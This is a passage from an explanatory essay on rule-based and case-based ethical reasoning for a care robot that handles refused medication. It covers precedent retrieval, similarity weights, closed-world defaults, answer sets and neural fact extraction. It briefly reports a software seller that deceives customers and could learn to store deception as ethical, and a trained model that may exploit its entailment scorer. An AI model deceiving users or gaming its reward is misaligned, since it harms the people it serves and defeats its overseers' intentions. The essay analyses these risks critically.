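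A person describes the new case in a restricted language, which keeps different people's descriptions comparable. SIROCCO quickly searches for stored cases that share many facts with it, then compares the best candidates in more detail, including the order of events. It returns principles and past cases that may be relevant and leaves the verdict to the user. In McLaren's tests, SIROCCO predicted the relevant principles and cases better than both a version that did not use the board's links and a program that searched the full text of the opinions. The gain over the reduced version is more informative because it shows that the board's stated reasons helped with retrieval.

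Encoding the cases by hand was slow, and a language model can now do much of it. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) describes ProEthica, which breaks each of the board's opinions into nine components, including roles, principles and actions. It measures similarity separately for each component, so a user can see whether two cases share principles or only roles. In a test on 119 cases, it retrieved the board's cited precedents at three to eight times the rate of random choice and did better than a method that compared whole sections of text.

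Random choice is a low standard. A random list of ten of the other 118 cases will contain, on average, about 8% of those an opinion cites, so three to eight times that rate would mean finding between a quarter and two-thirds of them. The board may also have overlooked good precedents, which the test counts as errors when the program finds them. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) adds a second study, in which evaluators with engineering training judged each of the program's five ways of presenting a case helpful. That study does not measure whether they reached better judgements with the program.

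### A retrieval example

A care robot that used precedents to reach a verdict would need a measure of similarity. Suppose that a competent, informed resident refuses her vitamin for the second time, and the database contains two precedents in which a resident refused a dose:

| | New case | Precedent A | Precedent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `competent` | true | true | true |
| `informed` | true | true | true |
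| `repeated_refusal` | true | true | false |
| `serious_harm` | false | true | false |
| Judgement | ? | notify | accept |

A simple measure gives each predicate a weight and divides the weight of the predicates that match by the total:

similarity = (weight of predicates with the same value in both cases) / (weight of all predicates)

With equal weights, each precedent matches the new case on three of four predicates, so both score 3/4 and the robot has no verdict. If `serious_harm` has double weight, the total weight is 5. Precedent A scores 3/5 and B scores 4/5, so the robot accepts the refusal. If `repeated_refusal` has double weight instead, A scores 4/5 and B scores 3/5, so the robot notifies the nurse. The verdict changes only because of the weights, since the facts and precedents are the same each time.

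The weights of `competent` and `informed` don't affect the choice, since both precedents match on them. Whoever gives `repeated_refusal` a higher weight than `serious_harm` has decided that a resident who refuses twice needs a nurse, even if she is refusing a vitamin. A clinician could discuss this moral rule if it were written out in words, but it could go unnoticed for years as a pair of numbers in a retrieval program.

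Even with equal weights, the result can depend on whether a feature absent from both cases counts as a match. The formula counts the absence of serious harm in both the new case and B as a match. Many programs count only features that are present, and divide the number present in both cases by the number present in at least one. On this measure A scores 3/4 and B scores 2/3, so the robot notifies the nurse.

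Both of McLaren's programs offer a possible solution. Truth-Teller would probably class A as hard to compare with the new case, because serious harm is at stake in only one of them. SIROCCO's method would store the reason for the judgement in A. If the judge wrote "notify, because missing the dose would do her serious harm", A is irrelevant to a vitamin, however many predicates match. If the reason was that a second refusal may be a sign of depression, A is highly relevant. A precedent that consists only of predicates and a verdict leaves out this reason, which a person would look at first. R1 alone also decides the new case in favour of accepting, so a robot that retrieved A would need a way for its inference engine to resolve the conflict between the rule and the precedent.

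### What a comprehensive database could contain

A database can be comprehensive in the sense that it has an entry for every fact the rules may require, though no database contains everything that could matter to a moral decision. For `serious_harm`, that means an entry for each drug that each resident takes. A home with 40 residents on eight drugs each needs 320 entries, and a short program can list any that are missing. The list covers only the facts that the existing rules require, so adding a rule about fasting would create new gaps in the database.

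A complete log is harder to define, because nobody has a list of everything that happened to check it against. Precedents are scarcer still, and the engineers' board has produced only nine or ten opinions a year. *Are LLMs complicated ethical dilemma analyzers?* (2025) uses 51 dilemmas from scientific research, covering 15 kinds of problem, with an expert's opinion on each, and collects 145 supplementary dilemmas. A collection of this size could cover the 32 combinations of five yes-or-no predicates if someone chose the cases for that purpose, but not the million or so combinations of twenty.

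#### Missing and outdated records

The program for R1 to R3 treats a drug the pharmacist forgot as harmless to miss. The rule writer can fix this by adding a predicate, `assessed`, which is true only if the pharmacist has entered either "harmful" or "not harmful" for this resident and drug. R1 then requires `assessed`, and an extra rule notifies the nurse when it is missing. This causes some unnecessary calls to the nurse, mostly in the week after a new prescription.

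Outdated facts are more troublesome because they look like current ones. For example, a resident's kidneys could get worse, making it unsafe for her to skip a drug that she could safely skip in March. Each entry can have a date and expire after some months, and a change in her diagnosis or prescriptions can cancel it at once. Immediate cancellation requires the robot's database to receive changes from the medical record, which people also forget to update.

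Missing events can change a decision just as easily. Suppose the resident had refused her first vitamin from a night nurse who didn't record it. The robot would find no earlier refusal, `repeated_refusal` would be false, and the new case would match precedent B exactly, whatever the weights. Staff could prevent this by using the same log as the robot, but they will do so only if it takes a few seconds. The robot should also not treat a night without entries as proof that nothing happened.

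#### Privacy

A log with fewer gaps also reveals more of a resident's private life, including when she takes her medicine, what she refuses and perhaps what she says in her own room. The home can reduce the intrusion by storing only the event ("refused vitamin D, day 3") and deleting the sound and pictures it was derived from. It can also delete old entries and restrict who may read the log.

These measures make the system harder to correct. Without the recording, a nurse can't check whether the resident refused the vitamin or was on the phone. And if the home deletes entries after 30 days, `repeated_refusal` is always false for someone who refuses once every five weeks, because her previous refusal has already been deleted. The home therefore has to set the deletion period with the rules in mind. The simplest policy would be to keep recordings for a few days, long enough for someone to dispute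 an entry, and the bare events for as long as any rule depends on them.

Precedents raise the same problem, since other people have to be able to read them. The NSPE's board replaces engineers' names with letters, as in its opinion on the obligations of "Engineer D". This may be enough to hide one engineer among thousands, but in a home with 40 residents, everybody will know who refused her insulin in June even if the record leaves out her name.

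### Biased judgements in past cases

A database can be complete and current and still contain unfair judgements. Suppose staff at a care home have long called the nurse more readily when residents with a foreign accent refused a dose than when other residents did. A robot that follows these precedents will continue the practice and have a list of past cases to support it.

Leaving accent, sex and ethnicity out of the records helps only if the bias lies in the verdicts. If the staff also tended to judge residents with an accent as less able to decide for themselves, the value of `competent` is already biased, and the verdict follows correctly from a false fact.

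Some machine ethicists would store only judgements by people with training in ethics, and only clear cases on which they agree. That excludes hasty decisions and popular prejudice. But agreement doesn't guarantee that a judgement is right, since most people, including educated ones, once approved of slavery. Storing only clear cases also leaves few precedents for difficult ones, where the robot would need them most.

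Precedents have an advantage over a neural network's weights here, because people can read them. A program can search for pairs of cases with the same predicates but different verdicts, and a reviewer can then look for the reason. Either the judges were inconsistent or the cases differed in a way that no predicate captures. But to find out whether the inconsistency is related to ethnicity, the reviewer needs to know each resident's ethnicity, which the home may have removed for privacy or fairness. An auditor could hold that information separately from the robot's database.

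The selection of cases can also mislead a program that learns from them. *Canary in the Mine* (2025) uses language models to find common kinds of misconduct in 387 disciplinary cases against engineers in Quebec. The records suit that purpose, but they include only conduct that led to a disciplinary case. A program that learned from them alone would have few examples of engineers handling a difficult situation well and none of unnoticed misconduct.

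Things get worse if a system produces its own precedents. Honarvar and Ghasem-Aghaee describe a software seller of this kind in a 2009 conference paper, *Using CBR for Eliciting Applied Ethics of a Domain* (CBR stands for case-based reasoning). In their example, a customer wants an item that the shop doesn't have, and the seller hides the details of a similar one in order to sell it. The customer then reports how much pleasure and displeasure the purchase caused and for how long, on scales from 0 to 1. The seller multiplies each amount by its duration and subtracts:

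0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.04

Anything below 0.2 counts as "full unethical", so the seller stores the case with that label and chooses a different action next time. The method reaches a reasonable verdict on hiding the details, but only by luck. The score is slightly positive, so the customer got more pleasure than displeasure. An honest sale of a light bulb that the customer felt nothing about would score 0 and get the same label. A customer who never noticed the deception might report a lot of pleasure and no displeasure, and the seller would store deception as ethical and repeat it. A care robot that graded itself by residents' complaints would have the same fault, since residents with dementia may not remember what went wrong. Someone other than the robot therefore has to judge each event before it is stored as a precedent.

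### Filling the database with a language model

MYCIN's programmers had to get every fact from a specialist, but a language model can write thousands of facts in an hour for a specialist to check. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built a program that generates facts this way. It starts from one topic, such as Plato, and requests a set number of related concepts from the model, with labelled relations between them. It writes each answer as a Prolog fact with a short explanation, then repeats the request for every new concept, to a depth the user chooses. A human expert corrects the resulting file before anyone relies on it.

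To test the method, they generated databases of nearly 300 lines on each of 25 topics from history, literature and philosophy, and checked ten random lines from each. Of the 250 lines checked for each model, 248 were correct with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 249 with GPT-4.1. Claude's two errors were a garbled year in an entry on Thomas Aquinas and a relation that referred back to itself. These results are impressive, although some of the lines were Prolog housekeeping that contained no facts. The topics are also among the most written about in the world, so the results may not carry over to less documented matters, such as the effect of a missed dose on one resident with weak kidneys.

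They then tried to automate the check by comparing 76 facts with Wikidata, a large public database that volunteers edit. Only 36 matched. Another 26 seemed to be wrong, but in 24 of these the program had looked up the wrong item, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. Of the 62 facts that could be compared, 60 were therefore correct. Most of the remaining 14 were missing from Wikidata, which lists few of the influences of one thinker on another. A check of drug facts would have similar problems, because one drug has several brand names and "insulin" covers several products that act at different speeds.

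A language model's knowledge also stops at some date. Garrido-Merchán and Puente give the example of a model that still described Pope Francis as alive about two weeks after he died. Drug warnings change too, so the expert has to check each entry against a current source, which takes longer than judging whether it sounds plausible.

The main difficulty is the amount of checking. By their estimate, a run that requests 30 related concepts at a time and goes two steps beyond the starting topic yields about 25,000 facts in an hour, for $10.50. If one line in 125 is wrong, as with Claude in the test, about 200 of those facts are false. A pharmacist who spent ten seconds on each line would need almost 70 hours to find them. A care home would do better to request only the few hundred facts that the rules use and have a pharmacist check them all.

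Even a full check of the file would miss facts that the model left out. Garrido-Merchán and Puente count missing facts as errors in their formal definition, but they draw their test lines from the finished database, so their test can't detect them. Omissions are the more dangerous mistake for the care robot. If the model wrongly lists vitamin D as harmful to miss, a nurse makes an unnecessary trip, but if it omits insulin, R1 applies and the robot accepts the refusal. The pharmacist should therefore check that every prescription on the home's own list has an entry in the file.

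## How the inference engine reaches a verdict

An inference engine can apply rules in two directions. *Forward chaining* starts from the facts and adds conclusions until nothing new follows. *Backward chaining* starts from a question, such as whether to notify the nurse, and searches for facts that would settle it. MYCIN mostly worked backward, so it prompted the physician only for information relevant to the conclusion it was testing.

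### Forward and backward chaining

In *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), Poole and Mackworth give a forward-chaining procedure for rules that contain `not`. In simplified form:

```
derived := the facts of the case
failed  := empty
repeat
    if all conditions of some rule hold:
        add its conclusion to derived
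    if p is not in derived, and every rule for p has a condition that fails:
        add p to failed
until neither step adds anything new
```

A plain condition such as `refuses` holds if it is in `derived` and fails if it is in `failed`. The reverse is true for a condition with `not`. A predicate with no fact and no rule goes straight into `failed`, because nothing could make it true.

Suppose the robot offers resident 12 her insulin and she refuses. In the first round, the engine combines the offer with the pharmacist's entry `harmful_to_miss(resident_12, insulin)` and derives `serious_harm`. In the second round, `refuses` and `serious_harm` satisfy R2, so the engine derives `notify_nurse`. This is called "chaining" because the conclusion of one rule becomes a condition of the next.

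For rules without `not`, an earlier section of the textbook, *Propositional Definite Clauses*, proves that forward chaining is *sound* (everything it derives follows logically from the rules and facts) and *complete* (it derives everything that follows). It always stops because it uses each rule at most once, and with suitable indexing its running time is proportional to the size of the rule base. Rules with `not` still give every predicate one definite value if no rule depends on its own conclusion through a loop. R1 to R3 contain no loops, so each set of facts leads to one verdict. These guarantees cover only the step from facts to verdict.

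Backward chaining would begin with the goal `notify_nurse` and look for a rule with that conclusion. It would find R2, which requires `refuses` and `serious_harm`, and make these the new goals. If it could establish both, it would stop without having to determine `competent` or `informed`, the two facts that are hardest to infer from a short conversation. Forward chaining derives every conclusion it can, whether or not the question depends on it.

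The order in which the engine tests conditions affects how much work this saves. Poole and Mackworth recommend starting with the condition most likely to fail. It also makes sense for a care robot to start with conditions it can look up in the database, and to check whether the resident understood the warning only if the verdict still depends on it. But if the robot skips that check, its log won't show whether the resident understood, which the nurse who arrives may want to know.

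Backward chaining can also run forever. If one author writes that a resident is competent when her consent is valid, and another writes that her consent is valid when she is competent, the engine will go back and forth between the two rules unless it checks for loops. Forward chaining derives neither conclusion from these rules.

### Four sets of facts

The table shows what happens to R1 to R3 in four cases.

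| Case | Facts the engine receives | Treated as false | Rule that applies | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `refuses`, `competent`, `informed` | `serious_harm` | R1 | accept the refusal |
| 2 | `refuses`, `competent`, `informed`, `serious_harm` | none | R2 | notify the nurse |
| 3 | `refuses`, `competent` | `informed`, `serious_harm` | R3 | notify the nurse |
| 4 | `refuses`, `competent`, `informed` (missing the dose would do serious harm, but nobody recorded it) | `serious_harm` | R1 | accept the refusal |

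In case 2, one additional fact removes a conclusion that held in case 1. Ordinary logic doesn't allow this, because whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Logicians call reasoning that does allow it *non-monotonic*. People often reason this way, for example when they learn of an extenuating circumstance and take back a judgment of someone.

In case 3, the resident may have understood perfectly and said nothing.

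The engine receives the same input in case 4 as in case 1, so no improvement to the engine would let it distinguish the two. The robot accepts a refusal it should have reported, even though every step of its reasoning is valid.

### The closed-world assumption

The engine accepts the refusal in case 4 because it treats whatever it can't derive as false, a convention called the *closed-world assumption*. Reiter's *On Reasoning by Default* (1978) explains it with an airline timetable. Someone who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the timetable concludes that there isn't one. The timetable lists only the flights that exist, because there are too many nonexistent ones to print. But Reiter warns that the assumption presumes perfect knowledge of the field. If nobody knew whether the airline flew from Vancouver to Chicago, leaving that flight out of the timetable would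 amount to denying that it exists.

Once a pharmacist has finished her list of dangerous omissions, the inference engine can conclude that any omission not on it isn't dangerous, just as a traveller can conclude that a train not on the timetable doesn't run. Until then, a dangerous omission may be absent because she hasn't added it yet.

The alternative is the *open-world assumption*, under which an engine draws no conclusion from a missing fact. R1 would then need an entry stating that this resident can safely miss this drug. Case 4 has no such entry, so the engine would derive neither action. The robot would still have to do something. If it only waited, the resident would get no dose and no nurse would hear about it, so waiting would be no safer than accepting the refusal.

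Somebody therefore has to decide what the robot does when a fact is missing, and that is a moral decision. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one unrecorded drug in fifty is dangerous to miss. Notifying the nurse by default would then catch one dangerous refusal for every 49 needless trips, while accepting refusals by default would avoid those trips but leave the dangerous refusal unreported. A programmer who writes `not serious_harm` ranks avoiding the trips above catching the dangerous refusal, perhaps without meaning to. The `assessed` predicate, which is true only if the pharmacist has made an entry either way, puts the opposite ranking into the rules.

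When the robot lacks evidence about the resident's competence, R3 protects her health by default, so a broken microphone is enough to make the robot report a competent woman's decision. Many people would find this insulting if a human carer did it. The default is probably still right for a robot that only calls a nurse, but it would be wrong for one that could give the drug by force.

Reiter also points out that a program can answer questions without storing negative facts but needs them to catch bad entries. If one pharmacist enters a drug as harmful to miss and another enters it as safe to miss, the engine finds no contradiction unless somebody has written down that it can't be both.

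### Answer sets and moral dilemmas

Chaining gets stuck when each of two rules is an exception to the other:

```
accept_refusal :- refuses, not notify_nurse.
notify_nurse   :- refuses, not accept_refusal.
```

The engine can't derive either action until the other has failed. Answer set programming deals with such rules by guessing a whole set of conclusions and then checking the guess. The check has three steps:

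1. Delete every rule that has a condition `not p` where p is in the guessed set.
2. Delete the remaining `not` conditions from the other rules.
3. Run forward chaining on what is left. If it produces the guessed set again, the guess is an *answer set*.

Take the guess that she refuses and the robot accepts. Step 1 deletes the lower rule, because `accept_refusal` is in the guess. Step 2 shortens the upper rule to `accept_refusal :- refuses`. Chaining then produces the guess again, so it is an answer set. The guess that she refuses and the robot notifies the nurse passes in the same way. A guess with both actions fails, because step 1 deletes both rules and chaining produces neither action. A guess with neither action fails too, because both rules survive and produce both. The program therefore has two answer sets. (Real solvers search much more cleverly than by trying every guess.)

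Two answer sets can mean that both actions are fine. If a competent resident declines a vitamin, perhaps the robot may either tell the nurse or say nothing. Two answer sets can also mean that two duties conflict and nobody has ranked them. The output looks the same in both cases, so a robot that acts on whichever set the solver prints first may settle a moral conflict by accident. A more cautious program acts only on conclusions that appear in every answer set. Here the only such conclusion is that the resident refused.

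A program can also have no answer set at all. Poole and Mackworth's smallest example of a contradictory rule is "a if not a", and a moral dilemma can have the same effect. In the following lines, a rule with nothing before the `:-` is a *constraint*, which excludes any answer set that meets all its conditions:

```
:- accept_refusal, serious_harm.
:- notify_nurse, competent, informed.
```

The upper constraint forbids accepting a refusal that would lead to serious harm, and the lower one forbids reporting the private decision of a competent, informed resident. If both are added to the two rules above and such a resident refuses insulin she needs to avoid serious harm, the rules require the system to either accept her refusal or report it. Each action breaks one of the constraints, so no set satisfies both constraints.

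In a dilemma, the solver returns nothing, not even conclusions about other residents in the same program, whereas a person would still know everything else she knew before. A typing error can produce the same result. Programmers therefore often use *weak constraints*, which a set may break for a stated penalty, and the solver looks for the set with the lowest total. If breaking the upper constraint carries a penalty of 3 and breaking the lower one a penalty of 1, the robot notifies the nurse. The program can also report which constraint it broke, so the nurse can apologize to the resident for having been told. The penalties are moral weights, though, so the problem of who sets them returns.

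Marek Sergot applied answer set programming to a published dilemma about a group of people with diabetes. According to Dyoub and colleagues, he wrote the considerations as conditional commands that other commands can override. He thought that an earlier treatment, which set arguments and values against each other, represented the case poorly and would not scale to larger problems.

Answer sets contain what follows from the facts in the program, but a robot's beliefs about those facts may be incomplete or wrong. *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) notes that logic-programming approaches to norms offer practical implementations, but nobody has combined them with reasoning about belief. It proposes a small logic that covers norms and belief and reduces to ordinary propositional reasoning.

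### Separating events, causes, the good and the right

R1 to R3 name the right action directly. Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, want a program to work it out. They criticize an earlier program that forbade intentional killing but relied on the programmer to enter, for each action, whether it ended in an intentional killing. The moral reasoning was over before the program ran. Their own framework, written in answer set programming, has four models:

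- The **event model** simulates what happens after each possible action. If the robot accepts the refusal of insulin, the resident misses the dose and her blood sugar rises.
- The **causal model** traces which later events are consequences of the action, so that the program can hold the robot responsible for the rise in blood sugar but not for a fall that has nothing to do with it.
- The **model of the good** rates events as good or bad. A rating can depend on the number of people affected and on weights for the people and for the rights or values at stake.
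- The **model of the right** uses the causes, and in some theories the ratings, to determine which actions are permissible.

The event and causal models contain no ethics, so very different moral theories can share them. In the event model, a fact stays true by default until some event ends it. If the robot explains a drug on Monday, `informed` will still be true on Friday unless someone has written a rule that people forget.

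Causes are harder to trace than the framework's short rules suggest. Suppose the robot accepts a refusal in the morning, a nurse forgets the evening dose, and either omission alone would have made the resident ill. If something is a cause only when the outcome would not have happened without it, neither omission is a cause, because the other would still have made the resident ill. The NESS test from legal theory is better. It counts something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome, so both omissions are causes. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and Bourgne, 2022) gives a sound and complete translation of a formal version of this test into answer set programming.

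Berreby and colleagues demonstrate their framework with the example of a doctor who has three experimental treatments for a severe disease. Of 100 patients, Alpha cures 15 and kills 20, Beta cures 30 and kills 25, and Gamma cures 50 and kills 30. The remaining patients' condition does not change. Thirty of the patients Gamma cures survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The program applies eight theories of the right, once with a model of the good based on helpfulness and once with a model based on the right to life.

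| Theory of the right | Permitted if the good is helpfulness | Permitted if the good is the right to life |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid only purely harmful actions | all three | all three |
| Choose the least bad worst consequence | Alpha | Alpha |
| Forbid actions that do more harm than good | Beta, Gamma | all three |
| Choose the best total (act utilitarianism) | Gamma | Alpha |
| Follow rules that do more good than harm (rule utilitarianism) | all three | all three |
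| Code of conduct that forbids killing | none | none |
| Kant's formula of the end in itself | none | none |
| Doctrine of double effect | Beta | Alpha, Beta |

The doctrine of double effect permits a harmful side effect if the good is proportionate, but never harm as a means to the good. It therefore rules out Gamma, a treatment that kills some people and uses their organs to cure others. The program needs the causal model to reach this verdict, because a list of how many people each treatment cures and kills doesn't show that Gamma's deaths bring about its cures.

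Act utilitarianism switches from Gamma to Alpha when the doctor changes the model of the good from helpfulness to rights. Under helpfulness, patients whose condition doesn't change add nothing to the score, so the totals are −5, 5 and 20. Under rights, every event that involves people without violating the right counts as good, so these patients raise a treatment's score, and the totals are 60, 50 and 40. A pill that did nothing would score 100, more than any of the three treatments. I doubt that any defender of a right to life means this, but a single line in the model of the good is enough to produce it.

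The translation of Kant is doubtful too. His formula forbids treating anyone merely as a means, but the program's version forbids any action that affects people in a way that is not its aim. A treatment that cured 99 patients and left one as she was would fail, because nobody aimed to leave her that way. Berreby and colleagues call their rules one of many possible translations. People can at least find this fault by reading the rules.

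The double-effect rules contain a fault that is easier to miss. As printed, the condition about proportionate harm tests for `imp(benefitsCosts,A)`, but the rule it depends on derives `imp(benCosts,A)`. Under the closed-world assumption, the misspelt predicate is false, so the printed program would permit Alpha even with helpfulness as the good, although Alpha kills more patients than it cures. Alpha is forbidden in the published results, so the program that produced them presumably used matching names. Under each theory in the framework, an action is permitted unless it is shown to be impermissible, so a spelling mistake in a prohibition permits the action it was meant to forbid, and the solver may not report an error.

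### Ties and conflicts

The framework assesses actions under each theory and leaves the choice between theories to someone else. Counting how many theories permit each action wouldn't help the doctor much, because with helpfulness as the good, four of the eight theories permit Beta, four permit Gamma and three permit Alpha. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) notes that there is no consensus on how to decide between competing ethical rules in a specific context.

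The simplest way to resolve a conflict between rules is a written priority, such as R2's over R1. Some engines instead apply general strategies that their designers chose for other reasons. One is to use the first matching rule in the file, so moving a line can change a verdict. Another is to prefer the more specific rule, which works well when one rule is plainly an exception to the other. A rule about penguins is an exception to a rule about birds, for example, because every penguin is a bird. The strategy works badly if the engine measures specificity by counting conditions. R1 has three conditions and R2 has two, so R1 would override R2 and the robot would accept a competent resident's refusal of insulin.

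Priorities can also change with the circumstances. *Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2025) presents a framework in answer set programming in which a controller can change an agent's behaviour mode, which affects the plans the agent chooses. A care home might want a different mode at night, when one nurse looks after everybody, but people should agree on each mode as carefully as they did on the original rules.

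In a tie, two actions are both permissible and equally good, so the robot can pick either, though staff can predict its behavior more easily if the choice is fixed. When two duties of equal weight conflict, picking at random hides the fact that somebody loses. The robot could instead choose the action whose worst consequence is least bad, or call a person. In the case of the refused dose, both methods usually result in the robot calling the nurse.

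#### When a rule and a precedent disagree

In the retrieval example, a competent, informed resident refused her vitamin for the second time. Under R1, the robot should accept the refusal, but with some weights the verdict in the closest precedent is to notify the nurse. The robot needs a policy for resolving this conflict, and there are three obvious ones.

If the rule always takes priority, precedents matter only where no rule applies. R1 to R3 cover every refusal, so the robot would never use its precedents. If the closest precedent always takes priority, one hasty judgement from last year can override a rule that clinicians, lawyers and carers discussed for weeks. Verdicts would then depend more on the weights in the similarity measure than on the rule base.

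A precedent should probably override a rule only if a person has marked it as an exception to that rule and recorded the reason. If the reason was that a second refusal may signal depression, the rule writers can add that as a condition of R1 and test it on other cases. Until somebody has looked at the reason, the robot should notify the nurse and record the disagreement.

Precedents can also help the engine interpret the terms in its rules. In common-law countries, a statute overrides earlier court decisions, but later decisions settle what its words mean. Past cases could similarly show what people have counted as `serious_harm`, while the rule would still determine what follows from it.

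### What a proof trace contains

A *proof trace* lists the rule behind each conclusion and the facts that satisfied its conditions. For the refused insulin it might look like this:

```
notify_nurse                                 R2
    refuses                                  learned component, day 9, 08:14
    serious_harm                             database rule
        offered(resident_12, insulin, 9)         robot's log
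        harmful_to_miss(resident_12, insulin)    pharmacist, day 1
```

Each indented line supports the line above it. A nurse who disagrees needs the source of each fact to know whom to ask, though the source isn't part of the logic.

*Knowledge Representation Issues*, another section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, describes three questions a user can ask such a system. "How" follows the trace down from `notify_nurse` to R2 and then to the pharmacist's entry. If the engine prompts a nurse to enter whether the resident is informed, she can type "why" to move up the trace, first to the rule that needs the answer and then to the goal that rule serves. "Whynot" shows why the engine did not reach a conclusion. In case 3, it would show that R1 failed because `informed` was missing.

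Conditions with `not` need special care. In case 4, a trace that lists only positive facts would show `refuses`, `competent` and `informed`, and nothing in it would look wrong. A useful trace also includes the search that failed:

```
accept_refusal                               R1
    refuses, competent, informed             learned component, day 9, 08:14
    not serious_harm                         no entry for this resident and drug
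```

With a trace of the derivation, a nurse can see that the verdict rests on a missing entry. An answer set solver normally outputs only the finished set, so programmers need an additional tool to reconstruct the derivation. How useful the trace is as an explanation also depends on who reads it and whether the facts in it are true.

### Replacing the engine with a learned entailment model

The *ideological inference engine*, a proposal from AI alignment research, keeps the layout of an expert system but uses language models for most of the reasoning. An ideology is a set of values written in ordinary sentences. People write the first sentences, for example as a charter. A language model then adds similar ones, and a filter can discard any new sentences that the existing ones don't support. An *entailment model*, a neural network trained to estimate whether one sentence follows from others,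 scores a possible action by how well a description of it fits the whole collection. Developers could use this score instead of human ratings to train another model, alongside that model's main objective. The proposal includes no experiments.

Its advantage is that nobody has to choose predicates in advance. For example, R1 to R3 allow hiding a tablet in yoghurt. If the charter included "staff must not deceive residents about their medicine", an entailment model would probably give this action a low score, even though nobody had anticipated it.

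In exchange, the design gives up soundness. An entailment model can give a high score to a sentence that doesn't follow, and such errors add up in a long chain. If each new sentence had a 95% chance of following from the ones before, and the errors were independent, a chain of ten steps would be free of errors about 60% of the time. The design also gives up completeness, since the model may miss something that plainly does follow. Forward chaining stops when there is nothing left to derive, but a language model can keep adding sentences for as long as it runs. The collection may also contradict itself without anyone noticing, and under the proposal even the starting charter need not be coherent. A score comes with no list of the rules and facts behind it. Developers can still ensure that the same input always gives the same output, as it does in the symbolic engine, by fixing the random numbers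 that the language model uses.

A further risk is that another model trained on the scores may learn behaviour that scores well but isn't what the people who wrote the charter wanted. The proposed remedy is to keep adding sentences to close loopholes, but by the proposal's own account, the entailment model stays fixed and can still be exploited.

For the refused dose, replacing the symbolic engine with an entailment model looks like a bad choice. The symbolic engine can work through all 32 combinations of the five predicates in well under a second, and the rule writers can check each verdict. An entailment model could be more useful to them before the robot goes into service. They could run it on a long list of actions the robot can physically perform and look for any that R1 to R3 allow but the charter seems to forbid.

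## How a neural network supplies facts about a situation

So far, `informed` has reached the inference engine as a ready-made fact. In most early prototypes, somebody typed such facts in. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* calls the part that turns sensor data into logical facts an *evidential reasoner*, and notes that the case studies it surveyed either used a very simple one or took the right facts from outside. One of the systems could veto an autonomous weapon's use of lethal force. Its developers assumed that the weapon could identify targets accurately in battle, and their test scenarios supplied the target information in advance.

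Programs that worked from text also had crude tools. Omari and Mohammadian (2016), in *Rule based fuzzy cognitive maps and natural language processing in machine ethics*, used latent semantic analysis, which represents words and passages as lists of numbers based on which words occur in the same texts. Their program then repeatedly updated the values in a map of concepts, using rules for how each concept affects the others, until the values stopped changing. It used fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, to get a decision from them. Latent semantic analysis ignores word order, so it gives the same numbers to "the nurse told the resident" and "the resident told the nurse", which modern language models can tell apart.

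### From a remark to a database entry

Suppose the robot offers resident 12 her vitamin on day 9 and mentions that her bones may weaken if she keeps missing it. She says, "I know, my bones. Not today." Her remark goes through five steps before the inference engine can use it:

1. The microphone and camera produce a stream of numbers. A program cuts out the stretch from the offer to the end of the reply and checks that the voice is the resident's, since it could also be a visitor's or the television's.
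2. A speech recognition network converts the sound into text. Another network scores the camera images, for example for "she is pushing the cup away".
3. The learned component combines the text and the image scores into one score for each predicate.
4. A formula turns each score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The usual one is 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), which turns a score of 0 into 0.5 and a score of 2.2 into 0.9.
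5. A program writes the results into the database with the day and the evidence.

The new entries might look like this:

```
observed(refuses,   resident_12, vitamin_d, 9, 0.97, "Not today").
observed(informed,  resident_12, vitamin_d, 9, 0.80, "I know, my bones").
observed(competent, resident_12, vitamin_d, 9, 0.90, "whole conversation").
```

Each step can lose information that a later step needs. If the speech recognizer writes "I know my phone's" when the patient said "I know my bones", later steps can't correct the error without going back to the recording. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, which can show whether "fine" means consent or anger. Storing the confidence score and the quoted words takes almost no space, and it lets a nurse see immediately that the 0.80 is based on four words.

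The database should not accept everything the learned component produces. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *CPUNeSy*, point out that a valid derivation from a false premise is just as convincing as a made-up chain of reasoning. If a language model could write any fact into the database, it could write `notify_nurse`, and the engine would report a verdict that no rule had produced. Their system therefore has a gate that rejects any proposed fact whose predicate appears as the conclusion of a rule, so only a rule can make such a predicate true. For the care robot, the learned component could write `refuses`, `competent` and `informed` but neither of the two actions, though the gate can't stop it from getting `informed` wrong.

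### Classifiers and language models

The learned component can have a separate classifier for each predicate. The classifier for `informed` is a neural network whose single output is its confidence that the resident is informed. *Semirings for Probabilistic and Neuro-Symbolic Logic Programming* (2024) treats such a binary classifier as one of the simplest ways to connect a network to a logic program. *Practical Challenges* recommends a similar division, with a separate evidential reasoner for each ethical feature, because recognizing a threat to someone's safety requires quite different methods from recognizing a threat to her privacy.

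A classifier can't produce an invalid fact, and developers can test it on its own. But it needs labelled examples, perhaps thousands of recorded conversations in which somebody has judged whether the resident understood. A care home with 40 residents won't have these. If the rule writers add a predicate for fasting, somebody has to collect and label examples of that too.

A language model needs only a definition of the new predicate in its instructions. *Neurosymbolic Language Reasoning as Satisfiability Modulo Theory* (2026) includes such a prompt, which instructs the model to list the true-or-false conditions in a task, find the facts relevant to each, judge whether those facts satisfy the condition, and support every value with specific facts from the case. A reviewer can check the cited facts, but even an accurate quotation may not support the value assigned.

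The wording of the instructions can also affect which facts the network extracts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), the language model Gemma-4 31B extracts moral dilemmas from passages of text, writing the circumstances as true-or-false variables and the two competing duties as formulas for a solver. The prompt tells the model to make the duties mutually exclusive where possible, since this is what makes a situation a dilemma. That instruction makes sense for collecting dilemmas, but a care robot that followed it might find conflicts that aren't there, such as one between a resident's autonomy and her health when she says "after lunch" and means it.

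#### A parallel from insolvency law

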